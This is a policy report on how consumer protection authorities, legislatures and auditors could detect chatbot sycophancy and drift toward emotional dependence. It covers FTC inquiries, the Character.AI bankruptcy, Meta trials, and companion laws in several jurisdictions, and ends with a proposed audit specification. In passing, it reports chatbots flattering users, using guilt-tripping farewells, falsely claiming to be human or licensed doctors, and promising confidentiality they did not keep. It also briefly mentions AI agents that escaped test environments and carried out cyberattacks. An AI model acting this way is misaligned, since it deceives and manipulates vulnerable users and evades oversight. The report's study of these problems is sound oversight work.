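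The FTC asked how each company makes money from user engagement, how it develops and approves characters, and how it measures, tests for and monitors negative effects before and after launch. It also asked what the companies tell users and parents about the risks, how they enforce their own rules, and what they do with personal information from chats.

The questions about money and testing are the most relevant to drift. Full answers could show whether attached users bring in more revenue and whether the company checked how the attachment affected them. But the FTC's published list of questions doesn't mention flattery, so a company could write at length about its self-harm filters without disclosing whether it measures sycophancy.

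The stated purpose of the inquiry is to protect children online, though the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* also mentions elderly people as a vulnerable group. The resolution cites media reports that some companies released companions without adequately checking the risks to children, such as chatbots that instruct them in violent acts or draw them into indecent role-play. The commissioners add that children may confide more in something designed to act like a friend.

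There are also legal reasons to start with children. A court is more likely to accept that a 13-year-old couldn't reasonably avoid an injury. The FTC can also seek civil penalties under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which it usually can't do for a company's first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

The FTC had not published its report by late June 2026, nine months after it issued the orders. Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, describe it as forthcoming. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told them the study would inform enforcement, but signalled a cautious approach. The FTC's last comparable study, of social media and video streaming companies, took 45 months from the orders in December 2020 to the report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear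 in mid-2029. It may also leave out what outsiders most want to know, because the FTC can't publish trade secrets and often combines companies' answers.

The study could still lead to a case sooner. The commissioners authorised every kind of compulsory process available to the FTC, including the investigative demands it uses to prepare lawsuits.

The FTC began a wider investigation in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed it on 30 September. The investigation concerns the risk that these companies' technology poses to consumers, and follows incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Investigators could also ask about sycophancy, but the FTC has not said they will.

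Advocacy groups try to direct the FTC's attention by filing complaints. In January 2025, three organisations filed a 67-page complaint against Luka, the maker of Replika, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). They alleged fake testimonials, deceptive marketing and designs that used people's vulnerabilities to sell them upgrades. The claim about testimonials is probably the easiest to prove, because whether a testimonial came from a real customer is a matter of fact. Anyone can file such a complaint, but the FTC doesn't have to act on it or explain why it hasn't.

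### How states and families obtain internal evidence

A state attorney general can usually demand documents before deciding whether to sue, but sometimes gets answers without a formal demand. After Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, questioned the company's leaders about the case and other reported harms to children. "They put some of their top people in a room with us," Bonta said of a meeting that included Sam Altman (Insurance Journal, 2025). Bonta had unusual leverage because California was reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure. Such meetings can produce quick changes, but the public doesn't learn what the company disclosed.

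Families have to sue before they can demand a company's documents. If the judge doesn't dismiss the case early on, both sides enter discovery, in which they exchange relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. A family's lawyers can ask for A/B test reports, staff messages and records of revenue from heavy users. The judge usually orders both sides to keep sensitive documents confidential, so the public may not see them until a lawyer uses them in court.

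Most cases settle before executives testify. A settlement can pay a family's costs and spare parents from testifying about their child's death, but it may also keep the strongest evidence sealed. States can hold out for product changes as well as money, but they too can settle that early.

### Meta's trials and how long they took

The social media cases against Meta show how much these powers can achieve. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, after investigators opened test accounts in the names of children. In March 2026, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading people about the safety of its platforms and for putting young users at risk, as MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports. The state's 1970 law allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the penalty equals 75,000 violations at the maximum.

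In August 2026 a judge added $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people, which brought the total to $942 million. The judge also ordered changes to Meta's products. AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that these include limits on how Meta's chatbots can interact with children and a cap on the hours that people under 17 can spend on its platforms. The product changes may matter more to Meta than the money, since the total is less than two days of its 2025 revenue and its share price barely moved. Meta said it would appeal.

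A group of 29 states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it designed features to addict children and hid the risks. The trial began in August 2026, but Meta settled with 47 states within days, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) puts the maximum at $17.1 billion, about a month of Meta's revenue. Meta also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours, better age checks and limits on features such as "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

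Outsiders can verify several of those terms with a test account, because they can easily see whether a phone gets notifications during a lesson. It would be much harder to check compliance with a settlement that required a chatbot to flatter people less, because that would take a rubric, a baseline and someone to repeat the measurement after every update.

The states announced the settlement almost five years after the *Wall Street Journal* published the Facebook Files, which helped prompt their investigation. By the time Instagram promised to protect teenagers, most of those who had used it in 2021 were adults. If a chatbot case took as long, the company would have replaced the model many times before the case ended.

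In the Los Angeles case, a single user won a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026. The jury found that the companies' negligence had been a substantial factor in harming the woman, who said she became addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling because Section 230 of a 1996 law protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

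That approach would be harder to use against a sycophantic chatbot, because the flattery is in the words. Lawyers could argue that training that rewards flattery is the design, but they would need internal records to show how that training works. But Section 230 should protect chatbot companies less than social media companies, because the chatbot companies' own models write the replies. Character.AI might answer that users write many of its characters.

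A separate New Mexico case suggests that false statements can cost a company more than harmful features. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that jurors found 26 wilful lies by Meta, on subjects including privacy, hate speech and misinformation. By October 2026, Meta had been ordered to pay $25 billion in that case, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026). A jury can compare a public statement with an internal document without deciding what caused a teenager's depression. Chatbot companies that make precise public promises about flattery or dependence would run a similar risk if their own tests contradicted those promises.

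### Character.AI from the first lawsuit to bankruptcy

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Several states then began investigations, according to *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). Other families also sued.

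In late 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was the largest correction in the case, and no court had ordered it. The company's lawyers and the state investigators probably made it more urgent, but the press and parents were also putting pressure on the company.

Mills reports that the company settled five families' lawsuits in January 2026. A court dismissed Garcia's case that October, after a settlement, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had manipulated the boy or what the company had known.

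Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026. The complaint drew on company records showing more than 21.6 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleged that the company had used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor, a claim that is far easier to disprove than a false show of affection.

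The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that 46 states and territories were investigating it by then, and that its chief executive told the court that potential investors were worried about litigation. Enforcement may therefore have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the app kept running.

Two days later, 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to deal with safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises their notice. The states had tried and failed to negotiate terms with the company before the bankruptcy, and only Kentucky's attorney general had sued.

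The notice relied partly on outside tests, citing Common Sense Media's "unacceptable" rating and a test by two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. In that test, a character posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". But the company discloses in its documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions. The states could therefore point to a specific false statement that anyone with an account might have found.

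It is not fully settled whether a chatbot's promise counts as the company's own claim. A Canadian tribunal held in 2024 that Air Canada was responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. Character.AI could argue that its characters are fiction, but a user looking for a therapist may not read them that way.

The states asked for conditions on any buyer, including age checks that don't rely on a stated birthday, no characters posing as doctors or therapists, crisis safeguards, and limits on training AI on users' chats. They pointed out that the ban on open-ended chats for under-18s was voluntary and that a new owner could reverse it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's 48-page draft contract included none of the nine conditions the states had set.

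The coalition grew to 42 attorneys general in November, when it opposed the sale of users' chats. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the data included users' IP addresses, risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged, and conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The risk scores suggest how much a company can know about its vulnerable users. An authority investigating drift could ask whether the number of high-risk users rose after an update.

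The only bidder Character.AI had disclosed for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when the company chose it to open the bidding. The states objected that the proposed contract would let the buyer ignore the existing privacy policy and users' deletion requests. They quoted the policy, which said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Bot Mutiny argues that the policy never ruled out transferring data to a new owner, which matters because bankruptcy law gives special protection to data that a company promised not to transfer. On 18 November a federal official appointed an ombudsman to examine the privacy issues. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge".

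Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It is buying the app, the brand, the AI models and adult users' accounts and chats. Disney is paying $20 million to license some of the technology, but not the app or the chats. Smirks and Pangs will not receive under-18 users' accounts or data, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needed the judge's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month.

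Excluding children's accounts is a real concession, but it only works if the company knows which accounts belong to children. The states argue that from 2022 to 2025 Character.AI had no adequate age checks and probably recorded many children as adults. Excluding the accounts also doesn't remove what the models learned from children's chats. In their November filing, the states asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. They cited cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models as well as data, including a 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over its app for children.

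Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If the states obtain those records, they can check Kentucky's allegation without relying on the company's description. The states should also ask the buyer to preserve old models, system prompts and test results, because without them nobody will be able to measure whether the characters become more manipulative under the new owner.

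### Italy's fine on the maker of Replika

Italy's data protection authority punished Luka, a companion company, without having to prove emotional harm. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million. According to Mills, the grounds were inadequate age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and a lack of transparency about how the company used that data.

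An authority can prove those violations from a sign-up page, a privacy policy and the company's answers to its questions, without a baseline, a rubric or evidence that users became lonelier. That makes data protection law a practical way to reach small companion companies. But Luka could comply fully by checking ages and rewriting its privacy policy, without changing how Replika flatters adults.

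The case also showed that a sudden, forced correction can hurt users. Replika restricted its romantic features in February 2023 under regulatory pressure, and users reported grieving the change in their companions. An authority that orders a company to make a product less seductive should probably require notice and a gradual change, unless the danger is immediate.

### Delay, staff and politics

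Consumer protection authorities are far too slow to stop an update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025, but they can investigate such an update long after it has been withdrawn if the company kept the evidence. An early order to preserve test reports, messages and old versions of the model would take little work and could matter more than a larger demand for documents a year later.

The FTC had roughly 1,200 employees in 2025 to deal with everything from mergers to telephone scams. A company such as Meta could need many thousands of pages to answer one document demand in full, and the agency needs people who can tell whether an A/B test report is complete. States partly solve this problem by working together, but when Character.AI went bankrupt, two years after the first family sued, a coalition of 40 attorneys general had produced only one attorney general's lawsuit against the company.

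Priorities also change with governments. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the three commissioners who approved the chatbot orders that September were all Republicans. In their resolution, they called for giving AI "the room to innovate and reach its full potential". In December 2025, in response to the administration's AI plan, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could generate fake reviews. State attorneys general help offset these shifts because both parties hold these offices, but most are elected, so they have reason to choose cases that voters will care about.

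### Free speech and the flattery of adults

Chatbot companies can argue that their products' replies are speech, which the First Amendment protects from government control. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined to accept, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. The settlement ended the case before a higher court could rule on the question.

A company's First Amendment defence would be weakest if it had made a false claim to sell subscriptions, because the First Amendment doesn't protect deceptive commercial speech. The defence would be stronger against a general order to praise users less. To enforce that order, a government would have to decide how much praise people deserve, and courts are suspicious of rules that depend on what a speaker says. An authority could reduce this difficulty by regulating the company's conduct, for example by banning it from choosing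 between versions of its product based on how many subscribers each one keeps.

Nearly all the cases so far concern children, self-harm or sexual content. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general urged AI companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator", in a letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025). In *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encourage children to use drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents. These harms are much worse than flattery, and authorities are right to deal with them first. Attorneys general have since objected to sycophancy itself in a letter asking for independent audits, but a letter doesn't establish what the law prohibits.

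As a result, companies have learned to keep children away from the riskiest features, but it remains unclear what companies are allowed to do to adults. An authority could test this by first bringing a case against a companion that uses flattery to stop people from cancelling, since it could measure the injury in dollars. A case against a free assistant that leaves people too sure they were right in a quarrel would be much harder to bring, because the users have lost no money, many enjoyed the conversation, and some of the harm falls on the friend or brother who never gets an apology.

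## Reports and audits that the law can require

Consumer protection authorities usually act after someone has been hurt, and in a case about flattery they would have to prove an injury that many users would deny. A legislature can instead require every company in a given category to report figures on a fixed schedule or admit an auditor, even if no one suspects the company of wrongdoing. Depending on what the law requires companies to measure, these reports and audits could give outsiders the data they most often lack, which is data from before a product changed.

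### What each law makes companies report

| Law | In force from | What a company must report | Would it show rising flattery or dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026; reports from July 2027 | Yearly, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention: crisis referrals and suicide protocols | No |
| New York, AI companion law | November 2025 | Nothing | No |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Yearly, on a public website: crisis referrals and protocol | No |
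| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | On its website and in the app: protocols and last year's crisis referrals | No |
| China, measures on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Safety assessments, to the provincial internet regulator | Perhaps dependence, but only to the regulator |
| EU, AI Act | February 2025 (manipulation ban); August 2026 (disclosure to users) | Nothing routine about companion products | No |
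| Australia, online safety codes and notices | March 2026 (codes covering companions) | Answers to the regulator's questions when it sends a notice | Only if the regulator asks |
| UK, Online Safety Act | 2025 (main safety duties) | Nothing, for the many chatbots outside the Act | No |

California's law was the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026). From July 2027, each operator must report how many times it referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The state office that receives the reports posts the data online. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) says the report "shall include only the information listed", so a company that measured emotional dependence would have to publish its figures elsewhere.

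A count of referrals is hard to interpret even as a measure of distress. If an app makes 10,000 referrals one year and 15,000 the next, its users may have become more distressed, its detector may have improved, or it may have 50 percent more users. Readers can't tell which, because the law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have. A chatbot that flattered users into dropping their friends would not affect the count unless those users also mentioned suicide or self-harm.

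The figures will also arrive late. The effects of a change in January 2026 would first appear in an annual total that the company reports 18 months later. The flattering GPT-4o update was live for about five days, or 1.4 percent of the period that such a total covers.

Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that both states restrict manipulative engagement techniques, which California's law does not. Oregon operators must stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Washington's restrictions for minors cover excessive praise meant to build attachment, and displays of loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. These restrictions come close to a legal definition of the behaviour outsiders look for. But neither state makes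 companies report how often it happens, so outsiders have to find out, for example by using a test account. Users can also sue, and in Oregon they can claim $1,000 per violation, as Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports.

New York's law applies to users of all ages and relies on notices. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* requires companions to tell users, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but users can't sue, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

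Reminders that the user is talking to an AI are the most common feature of the new laws. Twelve states enacted companion chatbot rules in 2026, and all of them require these reminders, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. Some companions do claim to be human. For a November 2026 article in *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips asked several companions whether they were human. Characters on Character.AI and Kindroid said they were, and one on Nastia described itself as "fully flesh and blood". Washington's law will require reasonable measures to stop such claims. But telling users they are talking to an AI does little against flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies swayed people just as much when they believed an AI had written them as when they believed a person had.

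The scope of many of these laws also depends on how they define a companion. Gluck writes that California's and Washington's definitions may cover general assistants, whereas Oregon's requires signs of a relationship, such as memory and unprompted emotional questions. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) argues that the distinction isn't meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features, including sycophancy. Virginia's approach makes more sense for drift, because the best-documented case so far involved ChatGPT, which wasn't sold as a companion.

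### China's treatment of emotional dependence

China has come closest to making companies measure dependence. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft required providers to be able to assess users' emotions and their degree of dependence on the product, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. Providers could not design their products to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. They had to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. The requirement to let users leave easily would rule out many of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues recorded in Western apps.

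The draft also required a provider to carry out a safety assessment at launch, after new technology brought a major change to the service, and on reaching 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covered the time users spent on the service, their ages, the handling of users at high risk, and complaints. App stores had to check that a service had completed its assessment and could refuse or remove one that broke the rules.

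A company that must reassess its product after a major change produces the before-and-after record needed to detect drift. But the company first decides whether a change is major. OpenAI expected the effect of its April 2025 change to be too subtle to announce, so it could have skipped an assessment in good faith. The reports also go only to the regulator, so other outsiders can't use them to check a claim or establish a baseline.

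A company can assess a user's dependence only by analysing intimate conversations, and the Chinese measures that require this assessment also forbid content that the state considers a threat to national security. A democracy could copy the duty to measure dependence and have companies report only totals, but companies would still have to watch their users more closely.

### The European Union and Australia

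The EU's AI Act bans the worst manipulation instead of making companies report on it. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

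A companion company that tested several guilt-tripping farewells and kept the most effective one might break the first ban. The ban would be harder to apply to a model that starts to flatter because its developer gave thumbs-up ratings too much weight, since nobody chose flattery as a technique and the authority would still have to prove significant harm. The list of vulnerabilities doesn't include loneliness, though a lawyer could try to fit it under a person's social situation. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) argues that the Act misses companions because its drafters had traditional AI applications in mind rather than relationships.

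The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported in spring 2026 that negotiators had agreed to simplify parts of the Act before most of it took effect on 2 August. The changes postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept this disclosure duty. As in New York, a company can meet the duty even if its chatbot praises everything.

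Developers of the most advanced models can also comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they assess serious risks and report to the EU's AI Office. The code singles out four risks, including "harmful manipulation", which means the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. A company could therefore assess this risk thoroughly without asking whether its users see less of their friends.

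In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protect children from harms such as sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm. A company that doesn't answer risks a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 also require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children.

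Of these four companies, only the one behind Character.AI had also received an order in the American FTC's inquiry. The Australian regulator can also require companies to report repeatedly. In 2024 it ordered Apple, Google, Meta and others to report every six months for two years on how they deal with child abuse material. It could use the same kind of notice to require a companion company to report its retention test results, or how often its companions respond manipulatively when users say goodbye, and then compare the answers over time. Its questions so far have concerned children and dangerous content.

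### Ofcom's paper and the gap in British law

In November 2026 Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, addressed harm that develops gradually in a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). As summarised in Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), the paper considers how a chatbot can seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance. The concern may therefore lie in how an interaction develops over time rather than in any one reply. Ofcom also surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. Of the children who used the internet, 81 percent had used a chatbot in the previous six months, and 9 percent of those users had done so for company or to have someone to talk to. If Ofcom repeats the question every year, it will have a modest baseline for children's use of chatbots for company, but not for any particular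 product.

Ofcom has little power to act on its own analysis. Its *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Online Safety Act does not apply to a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. A companion app that offers private, non-sexual conversation can meet all three conditions. ChatGPT's search function can bring it within the Act, but Ofcom says that even then the Act doesn't regulate everything a chatbot generates.

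The government has begun to close part of this gap. On 8 December 2026 it opened a seven-week consultation on how to use a new power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. As an example of the problem, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) notes that Ofcom could investigate X over sexualised images that the chatbot Grok had created, but couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Companies that fall under the extended rules could face fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue. The proposals cover only illegal content, such as child abuse images and encouragement of suicide, so they don't cover chatbots that flatter adults or make them dependent, both of which are legal.

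*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) recommends asking the developers of general models what percentage of use is "parasocial", meaning that people treat the chatbot as a companion. If a company published that percentage every month, using the same definition each time, outsiders would have reason to investigate a sudden rise after an update.

### What the attorneys general asked for

In a December 2025 letter, 42 US attorneys general asked 13 companies for independent audits of "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Character Technologies and the maker of Replika. The attorneys general wanted outside groups, including academics and civil society organisations, to be able to test systems before release without retaliation and publish their findings without the company's approval. They also asked companies to run their own safety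 tests before release and to notify users exposed to such harmful outputs, much as companies do after a data breach. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit.

These terms would fix several weaknesses of existing checks. An audit before release could prevent harm, and a right to publish would stop a company from hiding a bad result. But the letter left hard questions unanswered, including how much flattery would count as a failure and who would measure it. It was also only a request, so the states would have had to sue under their general consumer laws to enforce it, and injury is difficult to prove in such cases.

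None of the companies appears to have publicly accepted the full list. Several publish their own sycophancy scores, but those come from tests that the companies design and run. OpenAI went furthest towards accepting outside audits, though only on child safety. In January 2026 it and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure that included independent child-safety audits. By early August, each house of the state's legislature had passed a bill with a similar requirement. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) reports that the bills would also require age verification and a yearly risk assessment, and that the auditor would submit the audit report to the attorney general. Having the auditor submit the report would prevent the company from toning it down first.

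Connecticut's 2026 online safety law includes a pilot programme for up to five "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Several approved auditors could develop competing methods, but if companies are allowed to choose among them, the most lenient auditor could attract the most customers.

### The assessments that missed Cambridge Analytica

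American regulators have required outside assessments of a technology company before, and the first attempt went badly. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges over its privacy practices. The order required an independent professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), subject to FTC approval.

In December 2015 Facebook learned from a newspaper that an academic had passed data from a personality quiz to Cambridge Analytica. PwC's next assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017, a period that included this discovery. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The public learned the scale of the misuse from journalists in March 2018.

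In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, attributed part of the failure to the FTC's orders, which required assessments rather than audits. Assessments are weaker because the assessor can give an opinion on the company's own description of its controls, while an auditor independently tests the facts against a standard that the company didn't write.

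A chatbot company could easily pass that kind of assessment. By February 2025, OpenAI had published rules of behaviour that barred its models from being sycophantic. An assessor who checked then whether the company had a policy would have approved it. Two months later, OpenAI released an update that broke the policy. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and the assessor would have discovered this only by asking for one.

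The FTC corrected several of these faults in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order. The assessor now has to gather facts, take samples and run tests, and can't rely primarily on what management says. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and only an independent committee of its board can dismiss the assessor. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. The better rules evidently produced a more critical assessment, though the FTC and Meta later argued about the consequences.

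### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's DSA requires each of the largest platforms and search engines designated under the Act to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must have no conflicts of interest. It can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than 10 years in a row and can't take a fee that depends on the result. The auditor examines whether the company has met its duties under the Act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has one month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain in writing why it won't.

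These rules specify what happens after a failure more clearly than most proposals for AI do. The company must also publish the audit report, although it can remove confidential information. But the company chooses its own auditor. The first reports, published in late 2024, came mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. Some of those auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which were often the duties the public most wanted to know about.

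The audits also measure drift only indirectly. The DSA requires platforms to assess risks to users' mental well-being, and the auditor checks whether the company did this diligently. A company could carefully assess emotional dependence, receive a positive opinion, and release a more flattering model the next month without the auditor having to test any of the new model's conversations.

The first platforms the Commission designated had to publish their audits about 19 months after designation. On the same schedule, the first public audit of ChatGPT would appear in spring 2028, three years after the update that made it flatter users. By then auditors would be examining products that few people still used. Researchers with data access under Article 40 of the same Act might report findings sooner.

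### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

An auditor that wants a company to hire it again has a reason to report favorably on that company. The best evidence that this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a set fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. Judging whether a chatbot flatters its users is also harder than measuring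 smoke, so an auditor of chatbots would have more room to be lenient without anyone noticing.

Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that the law should also give a role to auditors who have no contract with the company. They propose a national incident reporting system, which would help auditors choose targets, and an oversight board that would accredit auditors and help them get access. These auditors can look for harms the company never thought of, because they aren't limited to a scope the company has agreed to, as hired auditors usually are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) focuses on the depth of audits and proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification. Detecting drift, meaning changes in a system's behavior over time, requires checks at the continuous end of that range, because a company can replace a version a week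 after it is audited.

Publishing an audit can make companies fix their products even when the auditor has no legal powers. The *Gender Shades* audit of 2018 reported that facial analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other groups. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three companies' error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31 percent of them. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it supports publishing results by product. Publicity may be less effective against flattery, because users may like being flattered, whereas customers had no reason to like facial analysis errors.

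A law can also fail because companies decide that it doesn't apply to them. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The law gave employers wide discretion to decide whether their tools were covered. A law that requires audits only of "companion" products would likewise let chatbot companies decide that their products aren't covered.

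Compulsory reporting also faces a constitutional objection in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because the law probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A company could argue that having to publish its own view of what counts as sycophancy would also compel such speech. It would have a weaker argument against handing over a dated list of software changes, or against an auditor publishing the auditor's own findings.

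### A specification for an audit of drift

A workable law would cover any chatbot that holds open-ended personal conversations with more than 1 million people a month in the country, whatever the company calls it.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The regulator assigns one at random from an accredited list, for three years at most |
| Payment | Companies pay a levy into a fund, and the regulator pays a fixed fee from it |
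| Change log | The company records every change to the model, system prompt, memory, filters and model switching within 24 hours |
| Stored evidence | The company keeps old versions, A/B test reports and launch decisions for three years |
| Real conversations | The auditor scores random samples from before and after each major change, inside the company's secure system |
| Live tests | The auditor runs new and long-standing test accounts every day without identifying them to the company |
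| Users | The auditor surveys randomly chosen users twice a year, including heavy users, about their contact with other people |
| Publication | The auditor publishes the results for each product every quarter; the company can ask to remove secrets but not scores |

The change log is the most important item, because occasional inspections would usually miss short episodes. An auditor who examined 12 random days a year would have about a 15 percent chance of seeing a version that was live for five days. With a complete log, the auditor can examine the days just before and after each change. The daily tests then serve mainly to check the log. If the chatbot's behaviour changes suddenly and the company has recorded no change, the auditor should ask why.

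Suppose the log records an update on 1 March. The auditor draws 2,000 conversations from the month before and 2,000 from the month after, at most one per user. If the share with unwarranted agreement rises from 20 to 25 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Users might still have asked for different things in March, perhaps because of a news story, so the auditor also gives the same 500 scenarios to the stored old version and the new one. If the new version flatters more, the product has changed.

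The judge should score emotional support separately from unwarranted agreement, as Pulipaka and colleagues do. For companion products, the judge should focus on moments when the user steps out of the role-play, says goodnight or tries to cancel. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* points out that the engineering association IEEE published a recommended practice on emulated empathy in June 2026, which the auditor could use as a starting point for the rubric.

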